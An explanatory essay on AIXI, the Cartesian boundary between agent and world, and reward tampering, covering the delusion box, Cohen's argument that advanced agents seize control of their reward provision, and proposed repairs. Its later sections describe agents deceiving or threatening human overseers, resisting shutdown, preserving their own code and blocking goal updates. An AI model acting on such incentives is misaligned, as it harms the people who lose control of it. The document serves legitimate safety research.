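# AIXI, the Cartesian boundary and shared reward: can ideal agents be rewarded from outside their own computation?

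## How AIXI works, and what separates it from its world

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. It considers every world that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He combined Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of prediction with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing a series of actions under uncertainty. No physical machine could run AIXI, but researchers in agent foundations, the study of what goal-directed agents are and how they ought to reason, use it as a reference point for agents that could exist.

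A person, an animal or a robot differs from AIXI in more than computing power. AIXI is outside its world and exchanges only actions, observations and rewards with it, whereas the others are part of the world and run on its physics. This separation makes reward puzzling, because if a reward comes from outside the agent, something else has to produce it. It is also not obvious whether several such agents could have the same reward, or even what "the same" would mean.

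### The loop of action, observation and reward

At each time step *t*, the agent takes an action *a*ₜ, and the environment, which is everything other than the agent, returns a percept *e*ₜ. The percept consists of an observation *o*ₜ and a numerical reward *r*ₜ. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is called the history. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each possible action, for every possible history. An environment is likewise a rule that gives the next percept, or the probability of each possible percept, for every history and action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses a robot as an example. The robot's actions move its motors and send data over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from either a human supervisor or a module that checks for some preset goal.

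Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, following a fixed, finite table of rules. Given enough time, it can compute anything an ordinary computer can. The agent writes an action on one tape. The environment reads it and writes a reward and an observation on a second tape, which the agent reads before its next action. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, and the two work tapes are "mutually inaccessible".

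Up to this point the two machines are symmetrical. Reward breaks the symmetry because part of the agent's input now counts as good or bad. Hutter's practical reason for the asymmetry is that people will eventually be the environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

The agent's task is to maximize the sum of its future rewards, not just the next one. In Hutter's chess example, the agent receives a reward of 1 for winning a game and nothing before the game ends. An agent that looked only one step ahead would expect zero reward from nearly every move, so it would have no reason to prefer one of those moves to another.

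### Weighing every program

AIXI does not know its environment, so it cannot simply search through its options. It must also predict what the environment will do, and it uses Solomonoff's method for this. The method uses a universal Turing machine *U*, which can run any program written as a string of bits. If the bits come from fair coin flips, the chance that they spell out a particular program *q* is 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), where ℓ(*q*) is the length of *q* in bits. That is 1/8 for a 3-bit program and about one in a million for a 20-bit program. This chance is the program's weight before any data arrive. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. Once data arrive, only the programs whose output matches them are kept, and their weights give the prediction for the next symbol.

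The method predicts surprisingly well. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence. The mixture then gives the entire sequence a probability of at least 2^(−1000). Each time the mixture gives the true next symbol a probability below one half, the probability it gives the sequence so far falls by more than half, so this happens fewer than 1,000 times, however long the sequence continues. For sequences that involve randomness, Solomonoff proved that the predictions converge to the true probabilities if a program can compute those probabilities.

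Hutter's step was to let the programs take actions as input. In the notation now standard, the universal mixture ξ (the Greek letter xi) is

$$\xi(e_1 \ldots e_t \parallel a_1 \ldots a_t) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu \cdot \nu(e_1 \ldots e_t \parallel a_1 \ldots a_t)$$

Here 𝓜 is the hypothesis class, the set of possible environments the agent considers. ν is one environment in it, and *w*_ν is that environment's prior weight, which is larger for simpler environments and never zero. The term ν(*e*₁ … *e*ₜ ∥ *a*₁ … *a*ₜ) is the probability that ν returns the percepts *e*₁ to *e*ₜ if the agent takes the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₜ. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, so ν assigns probabilities to percepts but not to actions.

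*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in ξ. Such an agent is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected reward according to the agent's own beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* compares it to an ideal scientist who starts with every hypothesis open and narrows them down, but who also has to earn a reward while doing so.

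### The formula, with a small example

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant write the same agent out in full. The formula in Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The present step is *k*, and *m* is the last step that counts. The rightmost sum adds up the weights of every program *q* that prints exactly the observations and rewards *o*₁*r*₁ to *o*_m*r*_m when *U* runs it on the actions *a*₁ to *a*_m. Everything before step *k* has already happened, so a program that would have printed a different past contributes nothing. The bracket holds the total reward from now until step *m* along one possible future. To its left, maxima and sums alternate. Each sum averages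 over the percepts that might come next, and each maximum picks the best action given the percepts up to that point. They are in time order because a later choice may depend on what the agent has seen by then. The "arg max" at the far left returns the best action rather than its value.

Suppose that only two programs matter. Under the first, which is 3 bits long, action L always pays 1 and action R always pays 0. Under a 5-bit program the payments are the reverse. The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 4/32 and 1/32, so the agent gives the short program a probability of 4/5 and the long one 1/5. With one step left, L has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and R has 0.2. AIXI takes L. (The formula skips the division by 5/32 and compares 1/8 with 1/32 directly, which leads to the same choice.)

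AIXI then receives a reward of 0. The short program would have printed 1, so it drops out of the sum. Only the long program is left, so AIXI takes R from the next step on. A single percept overturns a four-to-one belief here because each program in the example makes definite predictions. An environment that assigned percepts only probabilities would lose weight more gradually.

Changing the rewards shows the value of looking ahead. Suppose L gives 0.5 under both programs, while R gives 0 under the short one and 1 under the long one. The agent can learn which program is running by taking R once, but not by taking L. With one step left, L is worth 0.5 and R only 0.2. With five steps left, taking L throughout gives 2.5. Trying R first gives 0.2 on average, followed by four steps with full knowledge. With probability 0.8 the agent returns to L and receives 2 over those steps, and with probability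 0.2 it stays with R and receives 4. The expected total is 0.2 + 2.4 = 2.6, so AIXI experiments without needing a separate rule for exploration. With four steps left, both plans are worth exactly 2.0, and ties of this kind affect how hard AIXI is to compute.

AIXI is optimal only on average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the prior, but that another agent may do better in any single environment. In the example above, an agent that started with R would have beaten AIXI in the world of the long program.

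The average also depends on the choice of *U*, since another universal machine might encode the second program in 3 bits and the first in 5. Hutter considered this dependence slight and called the model parameter-free, but later work treats it as more serious. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior", under which the agent strongly believes that any departure from some fixed policy will bring zero reward forever. The agent never departs from the policy, so it never finds out that the belief is false. Leike concluded that the Legg–Hutter score, the measure of intelligence on which AIXI ranks highest, is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the same choice of prior. AIXI is optimal by its own beliefs, and this is the only kind of optimality that can be assumed in cases with several agents.

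### How uncomputable AIXI is

A Turing machine cannot compute even the rightmost sum of the formula. A program may run forever without printing the right percepts, and Alan Turing proved that no program can decide in every case whether another will stop. However, a program can approximate the sum from below by running all programs in turn, a few steps of each at a time, and adding each program's weight to the total once it prints the right percepts. The total never falls, and it converges to the true value. The universal mixture is therefore lower semicomputable, which means that some program can approximate it from below in this way.

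Limit computability is a looser condition. It requires only a program whose successive guesses converge to the right value. The guesses may go up and down, and nobody can tell from them how close they are. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares this to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any point and always has a provisional answer.

A hypercomputer is an imagined machine that computes what no Turing machine can. The usual example is a Turing machine with a halting oracle, a black box that correctly answers whether any given program ever stops. This machine can compute exactly the limit-computable functions. But deciding whether machines with this oracle halt requires a stronger oracle, and so on, which gives a series of levels called the arithmetical hierarchy. Leike and Hutter worked out how many levels AIXI needs when rewards go on forever and later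 ones count for less, which keeps the total finite.

| Agent | Oracles enough for the best action | Oracles enough for an action within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its true environment | 1 | 0 |
| AIXI, with value defined recursively, step by step | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI, with value in Hutter's original form | 3 | 2 |

The left column is higher than the right because an agent that must take the best action needs an extra oracle to establish whether two actions have equal value or merely very close values. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best doesn't need this extra oracle. The bottom row is higher than the middle one because Hutter's original definition of value, applied to an endless future, considers only futures in which the percepts never stop, and no finite amount of computing can settle whether they will never stop. All the numbers in the table are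 upper bounds. As for lower bounds, Leike and Hutter prove that for some universal machines AIXI in its original form needs more than one oracle, and that the step-by-step version needs at least one, even with the margin.

The near-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable. Leike and Hutter think any model of a perfect agent must be limit computable, and that one that isn't would be "useless to guide practical research". But limit computability doesn't make an agent practical to run. Hutter constructed a computable variant, AIXI*tl*, which performs at least as well as every program of up to *l* bits that takes at most *t* steps per cycle and can prove a lower bound on the value of its own choices. Its running time per cycle is on the order of *t* × 2^*l*, and for *l* = 100, 2^*l* is about 10³⁰.

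The Alignment Forum article *unbounded analysis* uses the history of chess to explain why such an agent is worth studying. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of gears could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every line of play. No computer could run that search, and it took another 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. But unlike Poe, Shannon knew what had to be computed. Hutter makes the related point that unlimited computing power makes perfect chess trivial but does not help with driving a car until somebody has defined the task. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) calls AIXI the "perfect rolling sphere" of the theory of agents, after the frictionless objects that physics courses begin with.

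*Unbounded analysis* also describes the method's known weaknesses. Nobody can run the program, so mistakes survive longer, and a theorist may idealise away the thing that was confusing. Some researchers respond by turning complaints about AIXI into theorems about it, which is the programme of the essay sequence *AIXI Agent foundations*. AIXI Labs, a London non-profit founded by Cole Wyeth with Hutter as research director, hopes to prove safety results for agents of this type and then extend the best of them to agents built on language models. Whether results carry over depends a good deal on which features of AIXI come from its unlimited computing power and which from its position outside the world.

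### The Cartesian boundary

René Descartes held that mind and body are two different substances. By analogy, the Cartesian boundary is the assumption that agent and world are separate and affect each other only through actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist". The assumption is built into the structure of AIXI's formula, so one cannot remove it and leave the rest of the theory unchanged.

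To begin with, the policy is computed outside the world. The programs *q* produce percepts and take actions as input, and the maximisation that produces the actions stands to the left of all of them. No hypothesis available to AIXI is a world whose own workings determine what AIXI will choose, and none is a world that overwrites AIXI's policy. AIXI learns, in that its actions change as its history grows, but the rule that turns histories into actions stays the same. (Since AIXI is uncomputable and every *q* is a program, no *q* can contain an exact copy of AIXI either.)

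The world also cannot alter the channels. *q* reads exactly the action the agent sends, and the agent receives and remembers exactly what *q* prints. Some programs describe worlds in which somebody covers the camera, so that the observations go black, or cuts the cable to a motor, so that a certain action stops having effects. But no program describes a world in which the agent receives a different symbol from the one printed, its memory of earlier percepts changes, or something reaches it by a route other than the percepts.

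The agent goes on forever, or at least until step *m*, because every step in the formula has a maximum over actions and a sum over percepts. Wyeth and Hutter qualify this by noting that in the modern version, an environment's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance that the interaction ends at some finite time. But no hypothesis describes a world that turns the agent into a different agent, which then carries on.

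People who write about AIXI often compare it to a person playing a video game. Demski and Garrabrant call the player Alexei. He sees the game only on the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Their other agent, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, and has no controller. Demski and Garrabrant sort the difficulties this creates for her into four groups: decision theory, world-models that fit inside the agent, trustworthy successors, and conflict among the agent's own parts.

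Leike considers the Cartesian boundary accurate for a program that plays chess, Go or video games, but often false for agents in the real world, since the world they act on also computes them. A chess program also runs on a computer that somebody can unplug, but assuming a boundary is harmless there because the program's moves can't affect whether that happens.

### Reward as an input, and three ways to share it

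In the formula, each reward *r* appears beside an observation *o* in the output of *U*. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes the same arrangement in terms of tapes, with the environment's machine reading the actions and writing both the observation and the reward. AIXI computes a forecast of rewards. In the example with two programs, it computed that L was worth 0.8, and then the environment sent 0. Within the model, then, a reward can come from outside the agent's computation, because the definition puts it there.

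The reward signal is the number in the percept, and this definition leaves open what the number measures. Leike writes, "Where this reward signal originates does not concern us here", which is reasonable for the mathematics of learning but less so for a designer. The designer usually cares about something else, such as whether the robot has done its job, and the number is at best a measurement of that.

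One alternative is to give the agent a reward function instead of a reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does this by leaving rewards out of the percepts and extending AIXI to more general utility functions. In the formula, a utility *u*(*h*) of the whole history *h* replaces the bracket [*r*_k + … + *r*_m]. Ordinary AIXI is the special case in which *u* adds up the rewards in the history. With any other *u*, the agent does the evaluating itself, on its own side of the boundary, although the observations it evaluates still come from the other side.

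"Shared reward" is ambiguous because of the distinction between signal and function. Two robots that pick apples into one basket could share a reward in one sense if a scale under the basket sent its reading to both. They would then receive the same reward at every step, whatever else each of them sees. This sharing happens in the world, and the AIXI formula doesn't need to change.

They might instead share a function that each applies to its own history. Each robot counts the apples that its own camera has shown entering its own gripper. The rule is the same, but *u*(*h*₁) and *u*(*h*₂) are different numbers because the histories differ. When one apple is left on the tree, the robots compete for it. Two agents whose identical code includes the reward function share a reward in this sense, but not necessarily in any other.

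Finally, they might share a function of the state of the world. Both robots value the number of apples actually in the basket, *v*(*s*), where *s* is the state. Neither can gain at the other's expense, since both value the same count. But neither receives *v*(*s*) as an input, so each has to estimate it from its own history. If one robot saw the basket tip over and the other was looking elsewhere, they may work against each other even though they want the same thing. If the scale jams at ten kilograms, robots that receive its reading as a common signal will both keep getting ten and have nothing more to gain from picking, while robots that value the apples themselves have as much reason to pick as before.

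The AIXI formula has no symbol for *s*, the state of the world. The nearest equivalent is the content of a program's work tape, which the agent never sees. The tape is a poor substitute because different programs can print the same percepts in response to every possible sequence of actions. One program might simulate an orchard, and another only the pictures that an orchard would produce. The agent's history would be the same with either program, but only the first contains apples. To value apples, an agent therefore needs a rule for finding them on a program's work tape, and AIXI has no such rule.

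## One agent whose reward channel is part of the world

Suppose AIXI controls one of the apple-picking robots and gets its reward from the scale under the basket. The reading comes from outside the agent's computation, but the scale is part of the environment, so a program can predict the rewards only if it reproduces how both the scale and the apples behave. The scale responds to any weight. If the robot accidentally leans on the basket, the programs still consistent with its observations and rewards are those in which that lean raised the reward, and AIXI's formula treats a reward from leaning exactly like a reward from picking.

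The Cartesian boundary doesn't prevent this, because it protects the reward number only after the environment has output it. Before that point, AIXI's actions can affect the scale, the cable and the people who maintain them.

*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* presents the same openness as an advantage. The agent's goal is to maximise reward whatever the task, and it has to learn for itself what causes the reward, so a single design can take on many tasks. But nothing limits it to the causes its designer had in mind. Hutter recognised this difficulty in his 2005 book. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) notes that he discussed an AI that gets its reward from people and increases it by manipulating or threatening them. According to *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky also argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would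 not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave this worry a formal model. They divide the environment into an inner environment, which stands for the world the designer cares about, and a delusion box that sits between it and the agent. Each action has two parts. One part acts on the inner environment. The other is a small program *d*ₜ, which the box runs on the inner environment's output *o*ᵉₜ before the agent receives anything:

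$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the box passes everything on unchanged. The agent has to learn from experience that there is a box and that its actions have two parts. For AIXI, the box and the inner environment together are just another program *q*, so the model stays within the Cartesian boundary. The box stands for anything in the world through which an agent can affect its own inputs.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents. All of them weigh hypotheses and plan much as AIXI does, but they maximise different things.

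The reinforcement-learning agent, of which AIXI is a special case, maximises reward. It programs the box to replace every reward with 1, the highest possible value. Let *P* be the probability it gives to the existence of a box, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects per step if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *P* × 1 per step, even if the attempt earns nothing in worlds without a box. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P* × *r̄* + (1 − *P*) × 1, even if honest behaviour earns the maximum in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

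$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

This gives a probability of two thirds for an average reward of 0.5, and 91% for 0.9. These are upper limits, because both assumptions are as unfavourable to the box as possible.

The goal-seeking agent gets a one-time utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the value. The box can supply those observations directly. If the box needs three steps to supply these observations and the real route to the goal takes ten, a *P* above 2^(3−10), or 1/128, is enough for the agent to use the box. The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 for every observation it predicts correctly, so it has the box produce something easy to predict.

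Only the knowledge-seeking agent does not settle into using the box. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, and it learns nothing about the inner environment from output it has programmed itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that this design may suit a general artificial intelligence best. However, it poorly suits a designer who wants apples, because a knowledge-seeking robot would pick them only as long as it learned something by doing so.

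Of the three agents that use the delusion box, only the reinforcement-learning agent still sees the world, because it overwrites only its reward. The other two have to overwrite their observations, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code as well. In their simplest case, the code either stays as it is or turns into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and always gets a reward of 0. An optimal reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box then receives a reward of 1 for exactly as long as its code stays intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code.

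Ring and Orseau present these results as statements supported by arguments, not as theorems. The results assume that the agent has already explored enough to believe the box exists, so they don't explain why an agent that has only done honest work would look for one.

### Two explanations of the same rewards

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne took up this question in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Cohen explains their thought experiment in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the state of the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward. Because the measure is perfect by assumption, the usual complaint that the designer chose a bad one doesn't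 apply.

Two hypotheses explain the agent's rewards. Under the distal hypothesis, the reward is the number on the box, and so tracks the state of the world. Under the proximal hypothesis, the reward is the number the camera records. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always been equal, and both hypotheses fit the whole history. More honest work won't show which hypothesis is correct, because they disagree only about what happens when something comes between the box and the camera.

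The argument that this leads to catastrophe depends on six assumptions. Cohen defends each in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

He first assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does, including hypotheses about where its reward comes from. His example is an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to guess what counts as success in each game and test that guess.

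The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes weighing what it might learn from an experiment against what it might lose by running it. AIXI meets both conditions by construction, and it weighed an experiment this way in the example with actions L and R. Other agents need not meet them, and Cohen himself has designed one that violates the planning condition.

The argument also assumes that the agent has no strong prior bias against the proximal hypothesis. Cohen concedes that a chess program probably does have such a bias. For an agent that has seen only chess boards, "winning brings reward" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records wins. But an agent that does useful work in the physical world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity to its model.

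The next assumption is that the agent gives up little by running a test. Here it could briefly put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The test has only one possible result, because the reward is by definition the number that arrives. That result refutes the distal hypothesis, and from then on the agent maximises the number that the camera records.

The last two assumptions concern what the agent can do once it has learned how its reward works. The first is that an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, in this case lasting control over whatever produces its reward. The second is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any winnable contest. Cohen expects a contest because people would switch off an agent that merely blocked a camera, and because no degree of security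 is enough for an agent that adds up rewards over a very long future. Reducing the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million still raises the expected total, so the agent would keep using energy and materials that people need for things such as growing food.

One of the interviewers asked why such an agent would not simply change the number in its own memory, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that somebody might shut the agent down the next day, so changing the number would do it little good without control. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) had already reviewed the arguments that AIXI specifically would seek power to intervene in its own reward.

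For AIXI, the first four assumptions are enough to produce the test. Whether catastrophe follows depends on how much an agent can do in the world and how well people resist. No theorem about AIXI settles either question, and Cohen relies on judgement for both.

### When a test pays

A small calculation shows how the assumptions about planning, prior belief and cost interact. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.5 per step for 100 steps. Interfering with the reward channel yields 1 per step if the proximal hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Let *p* be the probability the agent assigns to the proximal hypothesis.

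Honest work throughout is worth 50. The alternative is to interfere for one step, then continue if it worked and go back to work if it didn't. This is worth

$$100p + (1-p)(0 + 99 \times 0.5) = 49.5 + 50.5p$$

which is more than 50 as soon as *p* exceeds 0.5/50.5, or 1/101. One test is therefore worth making once the hypothesis has a probability of about 1%. A failed test costs half a point once, while a successful one gains half a point on each of 100 steps.

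With *n* steps left instead of 100, the threshold is 1/(*n* + 1), so an agent needs a probability of one half with one step left and one sixth with five. With a million steps left, one chance in a million is enough. These thresholds are much lower than Ring and Orseau's two thirds because here the agent risks only one step and can then return to work.

For AIXI, the threshold can be stated as a difference in program length. Suppose that the shortest program for the proximal hypothesis is *k* bits longer than the shortest one for the distal hypothesis, and that only these two programs matter. The odds of the proximal hypothesis against the distal one are 1 to 2^*k*, and the test is worthwhile if 2^*k* is less than *n*. AIXI therefore makes the test if the difference is at most 6 bits with 100 steps left, or at most 19 bits with a million steps left. Each doubling of the horizon raises the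 limit by one bit. Only a fairly large bias would restrain AIXI for a long time, and the bias is plausibly that large for the chess program.

The threshold is low only because a failed test loses the agent little. If the operators responded to a failed test by switching the robot off for good, and it earned nothing afterwards, the plan would be worth only 100*p*, and the agent would need a probability above one half. The choice of universal machine also matters, because AIXI would never make the test if it had a dogmatic prior in favour of honest work. AIXI's formula therefore guarantees that it will interfere with its reward only when its prior makes the attempt look worthwhile, but that condition is easy to meet with a long horizon and an ordinary prior.

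### Repairs that leave the reward signal in place

One obvious repair is to shorten the horizon, since the threshold depends on it. An agent that maximises only the next hour's rewards has little to gain from a long struggle for control, but Cohen pointed out on the Hear This Idea podcast that it might look for a way to stop the clock that ends the hour. In his own design, the agent and a human operator stay in a sealed room, and the agent counts only the rewards it receives before the operator leaves. The operator then acts on what he or she has learned. The agent keeps its knowledge between sessions, but it can't act directly on the outside world, so it can be useful only through what the operator understands.

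Cohen's other proposal is a pessimistic agent, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and judges each plan by its lowest value under any of them. In the example above, honest work is worth 50 under both hypotheses, while the test is worth 100 under the proximal hypothesis and 49.5 under the distal one. The agent keeps working because 50 is more than the test's lowest value of 49.5. Pessimism also makes the agent avoid other new actions, including good ones.

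### Moving the evaluation into the agent

A more ambitious approach gives up the reward signal. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposes an agent that considers many possible utility functions, weights each by its probability given the history, and maximises the weighted sum. Percepts then serve as evidence about what is valuable, and a high number in a percept has no value in itself. The designer has to specify which percepts are evidence for which utility function. The agent may still have a reason to produce certain evidence if it can foresee that this evidence would favour a utility function that is easy to satisfy.

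Bill Hibbard's version defines utility over the agent's model of the world. The agent first learns a model from its history, then applies the utility function to what the model contains, such as the apples in the basket. Covering the camera with a picture of apples adds no apples to an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard calls this the natural way to avoid wireheading, in which an agent directly stimulates its own reward. The term goes back to a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a lever to send current into the reward centres of their brains, and preferred the lever to food. Hibbard grants that the method needs an accurate model, but replies that an agent with an inaccurate one will fail in much simpler ways first.

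His reply addresses accuracy, but the agent still needs a rule for finding the apples in its model. Hibbard narrows the problem by having the agent use only the most probable program. He also replaces the apples with people. The agent simulates the humans in its model to determine how highly they would value a given history, but someone still has to specify which part of the program represents a human.

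This utility function must also specify which values count when people's values change. If the agent uses people's latest values, it can raise its utility by making people easier to please. If it uses their values from a reference date that its designers periodically move forward, it has a reason to stop them from moving the date, since each plan assumes that the current reference date will stay in force. Hibbard proposes using the values people had just before each action, and giving a value of zero to any action that afterwards leads people to rate the same history more highly. The strictest version of the rule forbids such an increase at any later time, while two weaker versions are based on the average or the trend. An action that led people to appreciate an outcome more by teaching them something true would also score zero. Hibbard found it hard to imagine a proof that the agent would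 learn to avoid corrupting human values, and expected at best an estimate of the probability that it would learn this.

### Which part of the channel each repair protects

In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) sort these problems by what the agent's actions could change at each point on the path from the state of the world to the reward. They distinguish three set-ups.

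| Source of the reward | What the agent's actions might corrupt | What the repairs leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed reward function, programmed in advance | The reward signal, the function, the agent's observations | Corrupted observations, and mistakes in the function |
| A person who watches and gives rewards | The reward signal, the person, what the person sees | Nearly everything |
| A reward function that keeps learning from a person | All of these, and the data from which the function learns | Part of the problem with observations and data |

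Their main tool for the fixed function is simulation optimisation. An ordinary reward maximiser predicts which numbers it will receive. A simulation optimiser predicts its future actions and observations, and scores them with the reward function it has now:

$$\sum_k \gamma^k r_k \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \sum_k \gamma^k \tilde R_t(a_1 o_1 \ldots a_k o_k)$$

The reward maximiser's total is on the left. *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less, and *R̃*ₜ is the reward function at the present time *t*. If the robot could replace its reward function with one that always returns 1, the reward maximiser would foresee a reward of 1 at every step and make the change. The simulation optimiser would foresee an idle robot beside an empty basket, score this with its present function, and get 0. But if the robot could cover its camera with a picture of a full basket, the present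 function would give that observation the highest score. The repair removes the reason to corrupt the signal or the function, but not the reason to corrupt the observations.

Everitt and Hutter report mostly problems when a person provides the reward. Any history in which the reward is always 1 is optimal, however the agent brought it about. The agent can deceive, drug or threaten the person. It also has no explicit reward function with which to score its simulations.

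They put more hope in a reward function that keeps learning. People can then supply more than numbers, for example by comparing two past events or describing a situation that has not happened. From a number about only the present moment, the agent can't tell whether a situation is good or just looks good because of tampering, the same ambiguity as with the magic box and the camera. Information about other situations lets the agent cross-check, and with enough of it the agent can recover the true utility function even if some of the data are corrupt.

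But a function that learns from data gives the agent a reason to influence the data. The agent could avoid this by scoring its plans using only what the function has learned so far. Everitt and Hutter show that this removes the direct incentive to corrupt future data, but only for an agent that does not foresee changes to its own goals. An agent that does foresee them will try to stop the function from learning further, since each update makes its later actions worse by its current goals. If the agent without this foresight works out that people disapprove of stealing before its reward function has learned this, it will steal until somebody corrects it.

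*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) replaced the earlier report with an analysis of how tampering arises and which designs remove the incentive for it. In his essay, Cohen objects to both parts of the solution. He thinks an agent that plans with an explicit model would have no reason to tamper with a known reward function in the first place, because it need not model that function as something its actions could change. He considers tampering with the function's inputs the real danger, and thinks the paper's solution to it works only if the agent starts with a correct model of its environment. Nobody can write down such a model of the real world. Because the observations come from that world, controlling their source is as valuable to a simulation optimiser as controlling the scale is to AIXI.

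### Whether reward is a message

All these arguments assume that the agent maximises something that arrives through its percepts. Two groups of critics questioned this assumption in 2026, in response to the founding of AIXI Labs and to Wyeth's defence of AIXI as a model for safety research.

One critic objected that AIXI solves the wrong problem. People who train AI systems use reward to convey what behaviour they want, and AIXI's problem leaves out this purpose. Treating reward itself as the goal is a harmless simplification for a game-playing program too weak to cheat, but on this view it teaches us little about a capable agent. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's result is then unsurprising, because they studied agents whose reward never had to convey what anyone wanted. The critic added that current practice conveys this tolerably well, by training a model on a large body of text and then rewarding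 it on short tasks through a fairly secure channel. Developers would have a reason to abandon this practice only if its replacement also conveyed what they want.

The objection is right about the formula, which has no term for what the sender of a reward meant. AIXI may well model the sender in detail, but only to predict the rewards. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explicitly assumes the missing step, that maximising a reward sequence, once it exists, is enough to match the designer's intentions.

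This suggests letting the agent learn from richer messages, but Cohen argues in his essay that the kind of information makes no fundamental difference. Advice, demonstrations and corrections also reach the agent through some physical process, and an agent that is still learning about its world must consider the hypothesis that its goal concerns that process and not the person behind it. The critic doubts that this follows, because people learn what others want even though they know that everything they learn about each other comes through eyes and ears. AIXI is also not the solution to an assistance game, in which the agent has to work out a person's goal from what the person does, so an analogy with AIXI can't show how a good solution would behave. Cohen's argument is strong against agents whose goal is whatever best explains a stream of signals, but much weaker against agents whose goal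 refers to the person from the start. Nobody has yet written that kind of goal in terms of AIXI's programs.

The other objection concerns trained systems such as language models. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made it in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. During training, reward determines how the training procedure changes a system, but the system need not represent or pursue reward. One of the interviewers at Hear This Idea compared this to breeding dogs by selecting the best in each litter at a task, without giving any of them a treat. Over generations, the dogs get better at the task without ever learning that anyone is selecting them. A related complaint is that AIXI leaves out "inner alignment", whether a trained system pursues the goal its designers trained it for, because AIXI has its goal by definition.

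Cohen answers with the series of unfamiliar video games. To do well in them, a system has to treat the score as evidence about what it should be doing, and then act to increase it. He thinks this amounts to pursuing reward, and he expects that a system that has learned this strategy where it is necessary would try it elsewhere too. Humans don't devote their lives to stimulating their own reward centres, but Cohen replies that they aren't pure reinforcement learners, since they are born with many of their desires. The games show that a very capable system must be able to pursue a reward it observes, but not that it will do so in every setting. For that, Cohen relies on his expectation that the system would try the strategy elsewhere.

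Wyeth accepts that language models don't receive rewards while they work, but expects this to change as companies run them on longer tasks and keep training them during those tasks. He sees three ways a system might still come to pursue something other than reward. The mechanism that delivered rewards in training might disappear in deployment, the system might reconsider its goals once it became capable enough to reflect on itself, or it might have been pursuing something correlated with reward all along. After discussions with Cohen, he takes the last two less seriously than he used to. A system is dangerous only if its abilities generalize to new situations, and he asks why its pursuit of reward wouldn't generalize too.

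On inner alignment, Wyeth points out that AIXI has to learn how its rewards arise, and that it could stay wrong about this if its prior gives too much weight to a bad hypothesis. AIXI would still maximise expected reward, but might look from the outside like an agent with the wrong goal. Cohen agrees that the AIXI framework can express inner misalignment, though he doubts that very advanced agents will have this problem.

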